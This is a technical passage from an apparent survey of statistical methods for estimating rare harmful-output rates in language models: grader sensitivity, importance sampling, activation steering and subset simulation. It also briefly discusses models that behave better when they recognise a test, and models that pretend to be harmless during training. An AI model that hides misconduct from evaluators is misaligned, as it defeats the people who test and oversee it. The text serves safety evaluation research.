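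An assessor has to reduce the 5% by other means, such as using prompts that the model can't tell from real ones, or checking whether removing the signs of a test changes its behaviour. Comparing forecasts with real rates after release also helps. If OpenAI's models had behaved much better in simulation than in use, the forecasts would have been too low in every category. For GPT-5.4, they were too low in 12 categories and too high in seven. However, this comparison can't detect a model that avoids only rare and serious misconduct during tests.

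### Graders that miss failures

A clean test means that the grader flagged nothing. Let the grader's *sensitivity*, s, be the share of real failures that it flags. A prompt then leads to a flagged failure with probability sμ, so a clean test shows that sμ is at most about 3/n, and

μ ≤ 3/(ns).

With 10,000 prompts and a sensitivity of 80%, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%. A tester who doesn't know s can run the grader on known failures and use a lower limit. If it flags all 60 of 60 independent examples, the rule of three gives a sensitivity of at least 95%. (If both limits have 95% confidence, their combination has at least 90%.)

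This correction is small only if the known failures are like the ones that would occur in use. In the example population, 99.95% of failures come from the hazardous family. If the grader misses every failure in that family, perhaps because it accepts the fictional framing, its sensitivity in use is at most 0.05%. The bound then becomes 3/(10,000 × 0.0005), or 60%. A tester who had measured a sensitivity of 95% on other examples would instead report a bound of 0.032%.

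#### Repeated judgments

A grader's errors tend to repeat when it rates the same answer several times, so repeated ratings catch fewer additional failures than independent ones would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, based on 52,500 judgments by seven models that rated each answer ten times. Suppose a grader misses 20% of failures, and the tester counts a failure if any of ten ratings flags it. If the ratings were independent, all ten would miss a failure about once in 10 million times. With a correlation of 0.8 and a beta distribution of miss rates, all ten miss it 12% of the time, so the nine extra ratings raise sensitivity only from 80% to 88%.

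The study's graders checked answers to reasoning problems, and correlations may differ for judgments of harm. A standard model that treats repeated ratings as independent produced 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers that missed the true value in all 42 settings. It also underestimated the graders' total error rate every time, because ten identical ratings would indicate a very accurate grader if they were independent. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a beta-binomial model of the ratings raised the coverage to 90%. With human labels for a tenth of the items, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 to 3 percentage points in the settings where graders did better than chance.

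#### Combining human and automated labels

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose *constrained maximum likelihood* for combining a few human labels with many automated ones. If f is the grader's false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, the overall rate of flags is

f + (s − f)μ.

The method finds the values of μ, s and f that best fit both sets of labels. It limits s and f to ranges estimated from the human-labelled outputs, so that a few unrepresentative labels can't push them to implausible values. On two public datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that estimates the grader's errors separately at different levels of grader confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

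These gains apply to failures common enough to appear among the human labels. When failures are rare, false positives far outnumber them. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, 10,000 prompts from the example population produce ten false alarms and 0.2 real failures on average. According to the formula Shen and colleagues derive, an error in the assumed false positive rate then distorts the estimate 50,000 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. The practical solution is for people to review every flagged output. This removes the false alarms that reviewers correctly identify, but it doesn't recover the failures the grader missed.

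If the human-labelled set contains no failures, the limits on sensitivity also have no basis in data. The method's default range for s is then the middle 75% of a uniform distribution, from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes both a grader that catches nearly every failure and one that catches almost none. An earlier version of the work, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, instead took its limits from known bounds on the grader's performance. For rare failures, a tester would have to obtain such bounds by giving the grader examples from as many different families of failure as possible, and the bounds would still not cover a family that nobody had thought to include.

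## Importance sampling: making failures common and correcting for it

In ordinary sampling, nearly all the queries drawn are unlikely to fail. In the example population, 9,999 queries in 10,000 come from outside the hazardous family, and each of those has a one in 100 million risk of failure. *Importance sampling* draws queries from a different distribution, in which failures are common. It corrects for this by dividing the weight of each failure by how many times more likely the tester was to draw that query than users were to send it.

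### The estimator and its weights

Let p(x) be the probability that a query from the traffic is x, and let q(x) be its probability under the *proposal distribution*, the one the tester samples from. The tester draws n queries from q, records f = 1 for a failure and f = 0 otherwise, and calculates

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*. If the tester draws a query 1,000 times as often as users send it, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average value of one term is

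Σ q(x) × r(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) = μ,

so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true failure rate. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x)r(x) is. This is the *support condition*. If the proposal never draws some of the queries on which the model can fail, those queries drop out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

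An unbiased estimate can still vary wildly from one run to the next. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split its relative variance into two parts:

Var(μ̂)/μ² = (1/n) × [(1 − R)/R + D/R].

R is the probability that one draw from the proposal produces a failure, and D measures how unequal the weights of those failures are. The first part is large if few draws fail. The second is large if the proposal raises the frequency of some kinds of failure, relative to their frequency in use, much more than others. The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its real frequency. Then R is 1, D is 0, and a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because every weight would equal μ, the number the tester is trying to find.

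### When the tester suspects the right family

Suppose a tester sampling from the example population suspects the hazardous family and knows it makes up 1 in 10,000 queries. The tester draws 100 prompts from the family and gets about 20 failures. Each prompt has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 0.0001 × 20/100, or 2 in 100,000. With R = 0.2 and equal weights, the relative variance is (0.8/0.2)/100 = 0.04, a relative error of 20%. Getting the same precision from random prompts would take 25 failures, which requires about 1.25 million prompts.

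The 12,500-fold saving depends on knowing the traffic share accurately. If the true share is twice what the tester assumed, the estimate is half what it should be, and the reported error doesn't reflect this. Measuring a share of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million logged queries. A developer with logs can probably do this, since sorting old queries takes less work than running and grading new ones.

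The 100 prompts also measure only this family's contribution. The tester needs random prompts to bound the failure rate in the rest of the traffic, and 10,000 of them without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of 0.03%.

### Sampling prompts and sampling outputs

A tester can apply importance sampling to either the prompts or the model's outputs. For outputs, the tester samples answers from an altered model, the proposal, and weights each one by the probability that the deployed model would write it divided by the probability that the altered model would. Anyone who can run both models can calculate these probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. For prompts, the weight depends on the probability that users would send that exact text, which nobody knows, so testers instead use families of prompts whose share of usage is known, or artificial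 prompt distributions.

Importance sampling over outputs can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a single prompt. For a prompt outside the hazardous family, estimating the failure rate to within a 20% relative error would take 2.5 billion ordinary samples, but only 25 from a proposal that fails half the time and gives every failure the same weight. However, this measures the risk of that prompt only, and even a perfect estimate for a harmless prompt gives no information about a dangerous one.

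The choice of prompts can't remove the randomness in the outputs, so if the tester samples one output per prompt, the proposal over prompts with the lowest variance is proportional to p(x)√r(x). Kim and colleagues give p(x)r(x), which is optimal only if each prompt either always fails or never fails. In the example population, their formula sends 99.95% of draws to the hazardous family. Its variance is the same as that of random sampling, but in practice the estimates would be excellent. Nearly all the variance comes from failures outside the family, which have a weight of about 2,000 but a chance of only 1 in 200 billion per draw. When the weights are very unequal, variance can be a bad guide to how an estimator usually behaves.

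### First experiments with language models

Much of the early interest in applying these methods to language models came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from the limits of adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and developers train the model on them. Once such inputs are rare enough, the red team may not find any. The group proposed treating the red team's search as a distribution over inputs and estimating the small probability that the search succeeds. The group was especially concerned about models that pretend to be harmless during training. Such a model would probably slip up occasionally, so even a rough estimate of a tiny probability might distinguish it from a harmless one.

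Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token was independent of the others. They counted a failure whenever the model chose a particular next token. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

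Their first importance sampler raised the probability of each input token according to its estimated average effect on the target's score. It treated positions separately, so it could miss tokens that matter only in combination. The second took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target score. Both beat random sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton also note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights.

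An alternative method, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find a single failure. It takes the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output. The method did worse than importance sampling, but it is appealing for problems where searching for a failure is impractical. For example, finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash (a scrambled code of fixed length) is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the output is practically random.

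Correlation weakens this approach too, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events. In the Alignment Research Center's own illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, each with probability 1 in 100, and multiplying these gives 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one unusual input in a million activates all 20 together, the true probability is at least one in a million.

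Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The importance samplers often found no failures for the rarest targets and returned estimates of zero, which make the score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A tester of a deployed model doesn't have those true probabilities, so the estimate would stay at zero.

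### Learning where failures are

A tester who doesn't know where failures lie can try to learn this while sampling. The *cross-entropy method* searches a family of proposals for the one closest to the ideal. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the ideal proposal's probability and the candidate's. To minimise this divergence, the tester chooses the proposal that gives the highest weighted average log-probability to the failures found so far. The tester draws a batch, refits the proposal to its failures, and repeats.

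Kim and colleagues applied this to their arithmetic templates. Each slot in a template started with all its values equally likely. After every batch, they shifted the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the weighted distribution of values among the failures. After ten rounds, the sampler mostly drew values that led to failures, such as the fraction 2/7. They then mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution, a precaution called *defensive sampling*, which caps the weights at 10, 3.3 or 2 respectively.

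The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template where most failures involved an area of 35. With a 10% defensive share and the most votes per question, the median saving across the 17 pairs of model and template was much smaller, at 4.6-fold, and one pair showed no saving. The largest saving also depended on majority voting. On the same template, it fell from 156-fold with 16 votes to 1.06-fold with four. Users who get a single answer are closer to the four-vote case.

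These savings are also somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues took them from the best-performing sample sizes and kept only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate 98% to 100% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings that way.

The method also can't improve the proposal until a batch contains a failure. With 10,000 random prompts from the example population, the first round finds no failures 82% of the time, and ten such rounds find none 13.5% of the time. Classical versions avoid this by targeting a milder event first and gradually making the target more severe, an idea that staged sampling takes further.

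### Estimating the risk of one query

Angell and colleagues kept the query fixed and sampled outputs. They made harmful answers more likely by shifting the model's internal activations (*activation steering*), and used two methods to keep the steered model close to the original. *Mixing* blends the two models' probabilities at each token. In *switching*, the steered model generates the beginning of an answer and the original model generates the rest. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries to choose the strength of steering, the degree of mixing and the switching point. They then used one proposal per target model for all its queries.

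On the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that about 500 samples are enough to estimate risks around 1 in 10,000. They also tested it on 20 questions that invite flattery and 20 that invite invented facts. It did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

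The comparison doesn't validate estimates much below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. When the samples contained exactly one, the 95% interval for the true risk runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the reference figure is very uncertain.

They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request, the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. For another, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produce harmful answers quickly, so the upper ends of these ranges are believable. The lower ends are much less believable. A risk of 5 in a trillion would mean that the grader flags fewer than one in 100 billion of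 the model's answers to that request, including false alarms, and no automated grader is known to be that accurate. It seems more likely that the steered model rarely writes the answers the grader would flag.

Mixing the two models at every token gives only weak protection against very large weights. If the original model has a 10% share, each token's weight is at most 10, but an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so the limit for a 100-token answer is 10¹⁰⁰. The tester can keep every answer's weight to at most 10 by instead choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, using the original 10% of the time, and calculating the weight from that overall mixture.

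### Events as rare as one in a billion

Both steering and the cross-entropy method rely on examples of the failure. In *iterative unalignment*, Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to make the event more likely. The training is guided by a *surrogate*, a score that tends to rise as the event gets closer. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original, and the training procedure tightens this penalty when the importance weights become too unequal.

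They tested this on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token within 10 to 50 tokens of text. The true probability of these events can be measured accurately, even if the token never appears, by adding up the chances the model gives it at each step. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million from the original model. The savings for these events still exceeded 800-fold after accounting for training.

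Events that can happen in several ways were harder. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method needed fewer samples than ordinary sampling in all five cases, but once training was included, it was more efficient only for the rarest event, by a factor of 11. For three words in a fixed order, the best efficiency gain was a factor of 35. A severe harm can happen in far more ways than the six possible orderings of three words, and no surrogate for it is as direct as the probability of a word.

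Yang and colleagues also show that a common measure of accuracy, squared relative error, favors underestimates. An underestimate can't score above 1, but an estimate that is 100 times too high scores 9,801. In the example population, 10,000 random prompts give an average score of 5. A method that always returns zero scores 1, so it looks five times better. In one of their own comparisons, the event with the worst underestimates showed the greatest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

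### How a proposal misses a family

Suppose the tester of the example population doesn't know about the hazardous family and builds a proposal from known failures, all of them in the rest of the traffic. The proposal works very well there. It covers that traffic evenly, half of its draws fail, and the failures have nearly equal weights of about 2 in 100 million. After 10,000 draws, the tester has about 5,000 failures and an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100 million, with a reported error of 1%, but the true rate, which includes the hazardous family, is 2,000 times higher.

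This is worse than finding no failures. A test of 10,000 random prompts that finds none gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is loose but correct. The importance sampler's 95% interval, about 0.98 to 1.02 in 100 million, is wrong even though it is based on thousands of real failures.

The error is this large because the failures are clustered. The proposal misses only 1 query in 10,000, but those queries contain 99.95% of the failures. If the same failures were spread evenly over all traffic, a proposal that missed half the traffic would only halve the estimate.

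The proposal above breaks the support condition, so its estimate is biased. Restoring the condition hardly helps. If the proposal draws from the hazardous family once in a million times and leaves the outputs there unaltered, each such draw has a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100 and fails 20% of the time. A run of 10,000 draws then has a 0.2% chance of including a failure from the family. Such a failure adds 100/10,000, which raises the estimate to 1%. The average over all runs is 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, as it should be for an unbiased estimator. But 998 runs in 1,000 give an answer 2,000 times too low, and the other two give one 500 times too high. The estimator's true relative error is about 2,200%, but the relative error estimated from nearly every run is 1%.

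Unbiasedness gives a lower bound on the true failure rate. An estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times its own average at most 5% of the time, so the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence. This holds however unequal the weights are, and even if the proposal misses some failures. Unbiasedness gives no matching upper bound, which is the bound that matters for safety.

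*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns of the same problem in testing self-driving systems, where general-purpose samplers can badly underestimate the probability of a crash while standard checks detect nothing wrong.

### Checking the weights

The usual check is the *effective sample size*, here (Σw)²/Σw² over the observed failures, which falls when a few large weights dominate. In the missed-family example, the weights are nearly equal, so the 5,000 failures have an effective sample size of nearly 5,000. The largest weight is about 0.02% of the total, which would not signal a problem either. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, unseen kinds of failure can make the true inequality of the weights arbitrarily large while the observed weights look fine.

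A slightly better check is to average the weights of all the draws, including the harmless ones. The average should be 1, or lower if the proposal misses part of the traffic. With the hazardous family missing, it is 0.9999. In this example, harmless answers have weights of about 2 and failures have weights of almost zero, and with that much variation, detecting the shortfall would take more than 100 million draws.

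Chatterjee and Diaconis explain why such checks fail in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015). A check calculated from the weighted sample is accurate only if the sample already covers what matters. They also show that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. The proposal that draws the hazardous family once in a million times needs about 5 million draws, enough to expect one failure from the family. Random sampling needs about 50,000, a hundredth as many.

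*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for accuracy. As failures get rarer, the estimate stays accurate only if, for a failure typical of real use, its probability among real failures divided by its probability under the proposal becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. A tester can't check typical failures without knowing what they are, but can check any real failure found by other means, such as a user's report or another team's red-teaming. If a single failure from the hazardous family came to light, its weight of 100 would raise an estimate of 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 100, and this millionfold increase would expose the problem at once.

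### Mixtures and several proposals

Defensive sampling limits the harm from a poorly chosen proposal by drawing part of the sample from ordinary traffic. The table compares designs that each use 10,000 draws from the example population. "Aimed elsewhere" means the proposal built from known failures, which never samples from the hazardous family.

| Design | Chance of a failure from the hazardous family | Estimate without one | Estimate with one |
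|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary traffic | 18% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% ordinary, 50% aimed elsewhere | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| 10% ordinary, 90% aimed elsewhere | 2% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The mixtures satisfy the support condition and keep the weights small, but they are worse at finding the family than plain random sampling because they contain fewer random prompts. Those random prompts still give a valid zero-failure bound. If half the budget goes to 5,000 random prompts and none of them fails, the bound on the failure rate is no more than 0.06%. Reporting this bound next to the estimate of 1 in 100 million at least shows how much the estimate depends on having found every dangerous family.

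A mixture can also combine proposals aimed at different regions. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), the earlier version of the work by Arief and colleagues, explains that such a mixture controls the variance only if it includes every region that contributes substantially to the failure probability. They therefore calculate an upper bound instead of an exact estimate. They train a classifier to draw a deliberately wide boundary around the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. They can guarantee that no failure lies outside the boundary only if changing each variable in one direction never reduces the danger. This holds for the gap between two cars, since a smaller gap is never safer than a larger one, but prompts have no such ordering.

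Using several unrelated proposals makes the tester less likely to miss a family of failures. Suppose five teams each build a proposal and share the 10,000 draws equally. If just one team's proposal consists of prompts from the hazardous family, its 2,000 draws produce about 400 failures, and the combined estimate is within about 5% of the true rate. The four wrong guesses reduce the useful sample only by a factor of five. The tester should calculate each prompt's weight from its average probability under the five proposals, so that a prompt can't have a very large weight if any team draws it often. If the teams' separate estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the highest usually deserves more attention, since missing a family is the more common error.

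Agreement between the teams is harder to interpret. If each has a 30% chance of finding a given hazardous family, and the teams succeed or fail independently, all five miss it 17% of the time. But suppose a third of such families are ones that each team finds 90% of the time, and the rest are ones that no team would think of. Each team's chance is still 30%, yet all five now miss the family 67% of the time. Teams that start from the same public jailbreaks, use the same model to write prompts or rely on the same grader probably resemble the second case, and their estimates could agree closely at 1 in 100 million even if they all missed the same family.

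## Splitting: reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling works well only if the tester can build a proposal that makes the right failures common. *Splitting* methods approach a failure gradually instead, through a series of milder events that lead up to it. If each event F₁, F₂, …, F_k contains the next, and the last contains the failure F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_k),

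where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ given that F₁ has happened. The product can be tiny even if every factor is large enough to estimate from a thousand samples.

### Subset simulation step by step

The engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the best-known version, *subset simulation*, in 2001. It needs a *severity score*, a number that rises as an output gets closer to failure. With 1,000 samples per stage and a 10% cut, it works like this:

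1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random, run the model on each, and score the outputs.
2. Rank the prompts by severity and keep the top 100. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
3. From each survivor, make a chain of nine further samples by small random changes. If a changed prompt scores below the threshold, reject it and count the previous prompt again. The survivors and their descendants make up the next 1,000 samples.
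4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the samples are failures. The estimate is 0.1 for each cut, multiplied by the final fraction.

The random changes must also follow a rule that preserves the relative frequencies of prompts in the original distribution. The new samples then represent the part of that distribution above the threshold, so the fraction that reaches the next threshold estimates the conditional probability of reaching it.

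Suppose a tester makes four cuts and then finds 200 failures among the last 1,000 samples. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or 2 in 100,000, the failure rate of the example population. With an ideal severity score, the four cuts would narrow the traffic down to the hazardous family, which makes up 1 query in 10,000, and the final fraction would be the family's per-query risk. The run takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 prompts. The same number of random prompts would include a failure only 9% of the time.

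### Samples descended from the same survivor

If all the samples in a stage were independent, a stage in which a fraction f passes would add (1 − f)/(1,000f) to the relative variance. Each of the four cuts would add 0.009 and the final fraction would add 0.004, for a total of 0.04, or a relative error of 20%. Random sampling would need 1.25 million prompts to reach the same error.

But each survivor and its nine descendants resemble one another, like prompts in a family. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 at every stage except the first, whose prompts are independent draws. The relative variance becomes 0.009 + 5.5 × 0.031 ≈ 0.18, and the relative error is 42%, about twice the naive figure. Even this is probably too low, because the stages are correlated too. All later samples descend from the survivors of an early cut, so if those survivors happen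 to be unusual, every later stage is affected.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, handled this by treating a whole chain of related samples as one unit. Their method resembles splitting but has no fixed score thresholds. They studied 100-token continuations of one story opening by TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They used two scores, one for how hard the text was to read and one for the probability the model assigned to it. At each step, the sampler cut the text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version according to its score. The sampler favored extreme scores more strongly over ten rounds, and a reweighting formula then combined the rounds into estimates for the original model.

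To get error bars, they resampled entire independent chains and recalculated the estimates 100 times. This accounts for correlation within a chain, but not for the bias from chains that are too short. When they doubled the chain length, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100%. Adding more chains would have reduced the random variation but not this bias.

According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to reach texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. The comparison sample of about 4 million ordinary texts is too small to check that estimate. The method did find odd outputs in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times and still assigned the text a fairly high probability. Both scores have a useful value for every text, which makes gradual progress easy. Dorman and colleagues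 say that a tester would have to construct a smoother substitute for a property that almost all texts lack completely.

### Nonsense prompts and runaway answers

Applying subset simulation to prompts requires a way to change a prompt slightly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this by representing each prompt as 200 random numbers. Its framework, RareTrap, uses the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" language model to turn these numbers into 40 tokens, so changing the numbers slightly alters the prompt. The tester only needs to send prompts to the model under test and read its answers. The prompts are meaningless strings of characters from several scripts.

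The failures they studied waste computing power and are much milder than the harms at issue here. One was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, with length as the severity score. The other was extreme repetition, scored by how few of the answer's short word sequences were distinct. They tested ten open-weight models for both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only. These are some of the estimates for length, all with the same surrogate:

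| Model | Share of prompts with runaway answers | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort tested) | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.034% | 3,700 |

In 16 of the 40 estimates for open-weight models, the failure was common enough that at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced it, so no cuts were needed. To check accuracy, the researchers ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings and compared it with ordinary sampling. The average of the five runs fell inside ordinary sampling's 95% interval in all four settings, as did most of the single runs. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those settings. The lowest estimate in the paper is about 1 in 4,300, which is more than ten times the example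 population's failure rate.

The probabilities also refer to an artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues call them "controlled reference measures" and say that they don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which moved the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the share of runaway answers was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. The figure for Claude therefore means that about 1 in 3,000 of these particular nonsense strings produces a runaway answer. Multiplying it by daily traffic wouldn't give the number of runaway answers in deployment, but using the same surrogate for every model does allow a fair comparison between models.

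### Splitting half-finished answers

A tester can also keep the prompt fixed and split the answers while the model is still writing them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) borrowed a technique for this from molecular simulation. The model starts many answers with equal weights and pauses every so often. At each pause, the sampler sorts the partial answers into groups, then copies answers in sparse groups and discards answers in crowded ones.

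Suppose 1,000 partial answers fall into a group of 990 and a more promising group of 10. The sampler might adjust each group to 500 answers. The groups keep their total weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so each answer in the promising group has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. When all the answers are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones. This estimate is unbiased however the sampler forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it very noisy.

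A harm score tells little early in an answer, when there is not much text to score, so Liu and colleagues grouped the partial answers by similarity of the model's internal activations at first and by harm score later. They tested this on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M. For one story opening, about a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. They ran their method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The column for ordinary sampling below is calculated from the reference probability and the same sample size.

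| | Ordinary sampling | Activations, then score | Score only | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that return zero | 84% | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| Standard deviation, per 100,000 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The best version nearly always produced an estimate above zero, but the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated. Its variance was about the same as that of ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. Using the score alone was worse than ordinary sampling, because a few runs gave very high estimates. The average of the best version's runs was within 4% of the reference, but this close agreement is partly luck, because the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of about 28%.

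The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests. For three kinds of request to Llama, estimates from 1,024 samples were within 14% to 26% of the reference rates, which ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. But in the two cases with higher rates, ordinary sampling with the same budget would have varied about as much or less. The method was clearly better in the rarest case, though this is based on only five runs.

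In splitting, the original model writes every token, so the samples stay valid if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity after sampling, estimates from the versions of splitting that used activations stayed within 3% of the reference. Importance samplers built for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low at the broadest definition.

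### A family with no near misses

Splitting depends on near misses, because each stage searches around the prompts that came closest to failure. Suppose that in the example population the model either plainly refuses a prompt from the hazardous family or fails outright, and that it plainly refuses all the neighbouring prompts. The first stage is a random sample of 1,000 prompts, which has a 98% chance of containing no failure. It has a 10% chance of including at least one prompt from the family, but a refused prompt appears no closer to failure than any other, so the first cut will probably remove it.

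The later stages explore the rest of the traffic. If small changes to those prompts never lead into the hazardous family, and severity rises smoothly elsewhere, the run reaches only the rare failures outside that family. Seven cuts and a final fraction of 0.1 give an estimate of 1 in 100 million, from 7,300 prompts. This estimate is 2,000 times too low, although the naive relative error is only 27%.

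In the other 2% of runs, the first stage includes a failure from the family. This failure survives every cut, and has about ten failing descendants in the second stage and a hundred in the third. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times too high. As with the importance sampler that rarely drew from the family, the average estimate over all runs is about right, but hardly any single estimate is close to the true rate.

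A coarse grader can hide near misses. The judge that Angell and colleagues used had five possible scores. If 95% of answers score zero, the top 10% includes some zeros, so the threshold is zero and the cut removes nothing. RareTrap would still multiply the estimate by 0.1. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that they don't correct for this. In one test of Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and the run ended after six stages without an estimate.

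If the first stage finds no failures, its 1,000 random prompts put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The later stages can't tighten that bound, because their prompts aren't random draws from the traffic.

### What independent repeats can reveal

Repeating the whole procedure from a fresh random sample gives a more realistic error bar, because the spread between runs reflects the correlation within and between stages. The tester should average the estimates, including any outliers. In the example population with no near misses, the median of many runs would be about 1 in 100 million, while the average would approach the true rate. One estimate of 1 in 1,000 among many tiny ones is a strong sign that most runs are missing a family.

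A few repeats may not include such a run. With five runs, there is a 90% chance that all of them miss the hazardous family, and their results then agree with one another. It takes 35 runs to have an even chance that at least one finds a failure in its first stage. At 7,300 prompts each, those runs use about 255,000 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would contain five failures on average.

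Repeated runs also can't reveal an error that all the runs share. The best evidence comes from Parulekar and Liu, who applied splitting to a model's internal activations. Their sampler changes the activations just before the model chooses a token. The severity score is the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative until the target ranks first. At each stage, the sampler keeps the top 40% of 2,000 samples and takes 900 small random steps before selecting again. A probability distribution fitted to 65,536 real activations keeps these steps realistic.

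They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's small models, for which the true probabilities were known approximately. They ran it five times on each of 264 combinations of target token and input type. The typical variation between runs was at most about 25%, but the errors differed between targets by orders of magnitude. Variation between runs accounted for no more than 1.2% of the total variance in the errors, so close agreement between runs was almost no evidence of accuracy.

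The large errors seem to come from the fitted distribution rather than from poor mixing, since correlations between samples within a stage faded after about ten of the 900 steps. For the hardest type of input, a fitted normal distribution made 11 of 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low. A distribution with heavier tails reduced that number to one, though it still treated the activations' coordinates as independent. When Parulekar and Liu let extreme values occur together, the last of these large underestimates disappeared. This last improvement is weak evidence because it involves only one target, but it fits the earlier example of 20 features that one unusual input activates together.

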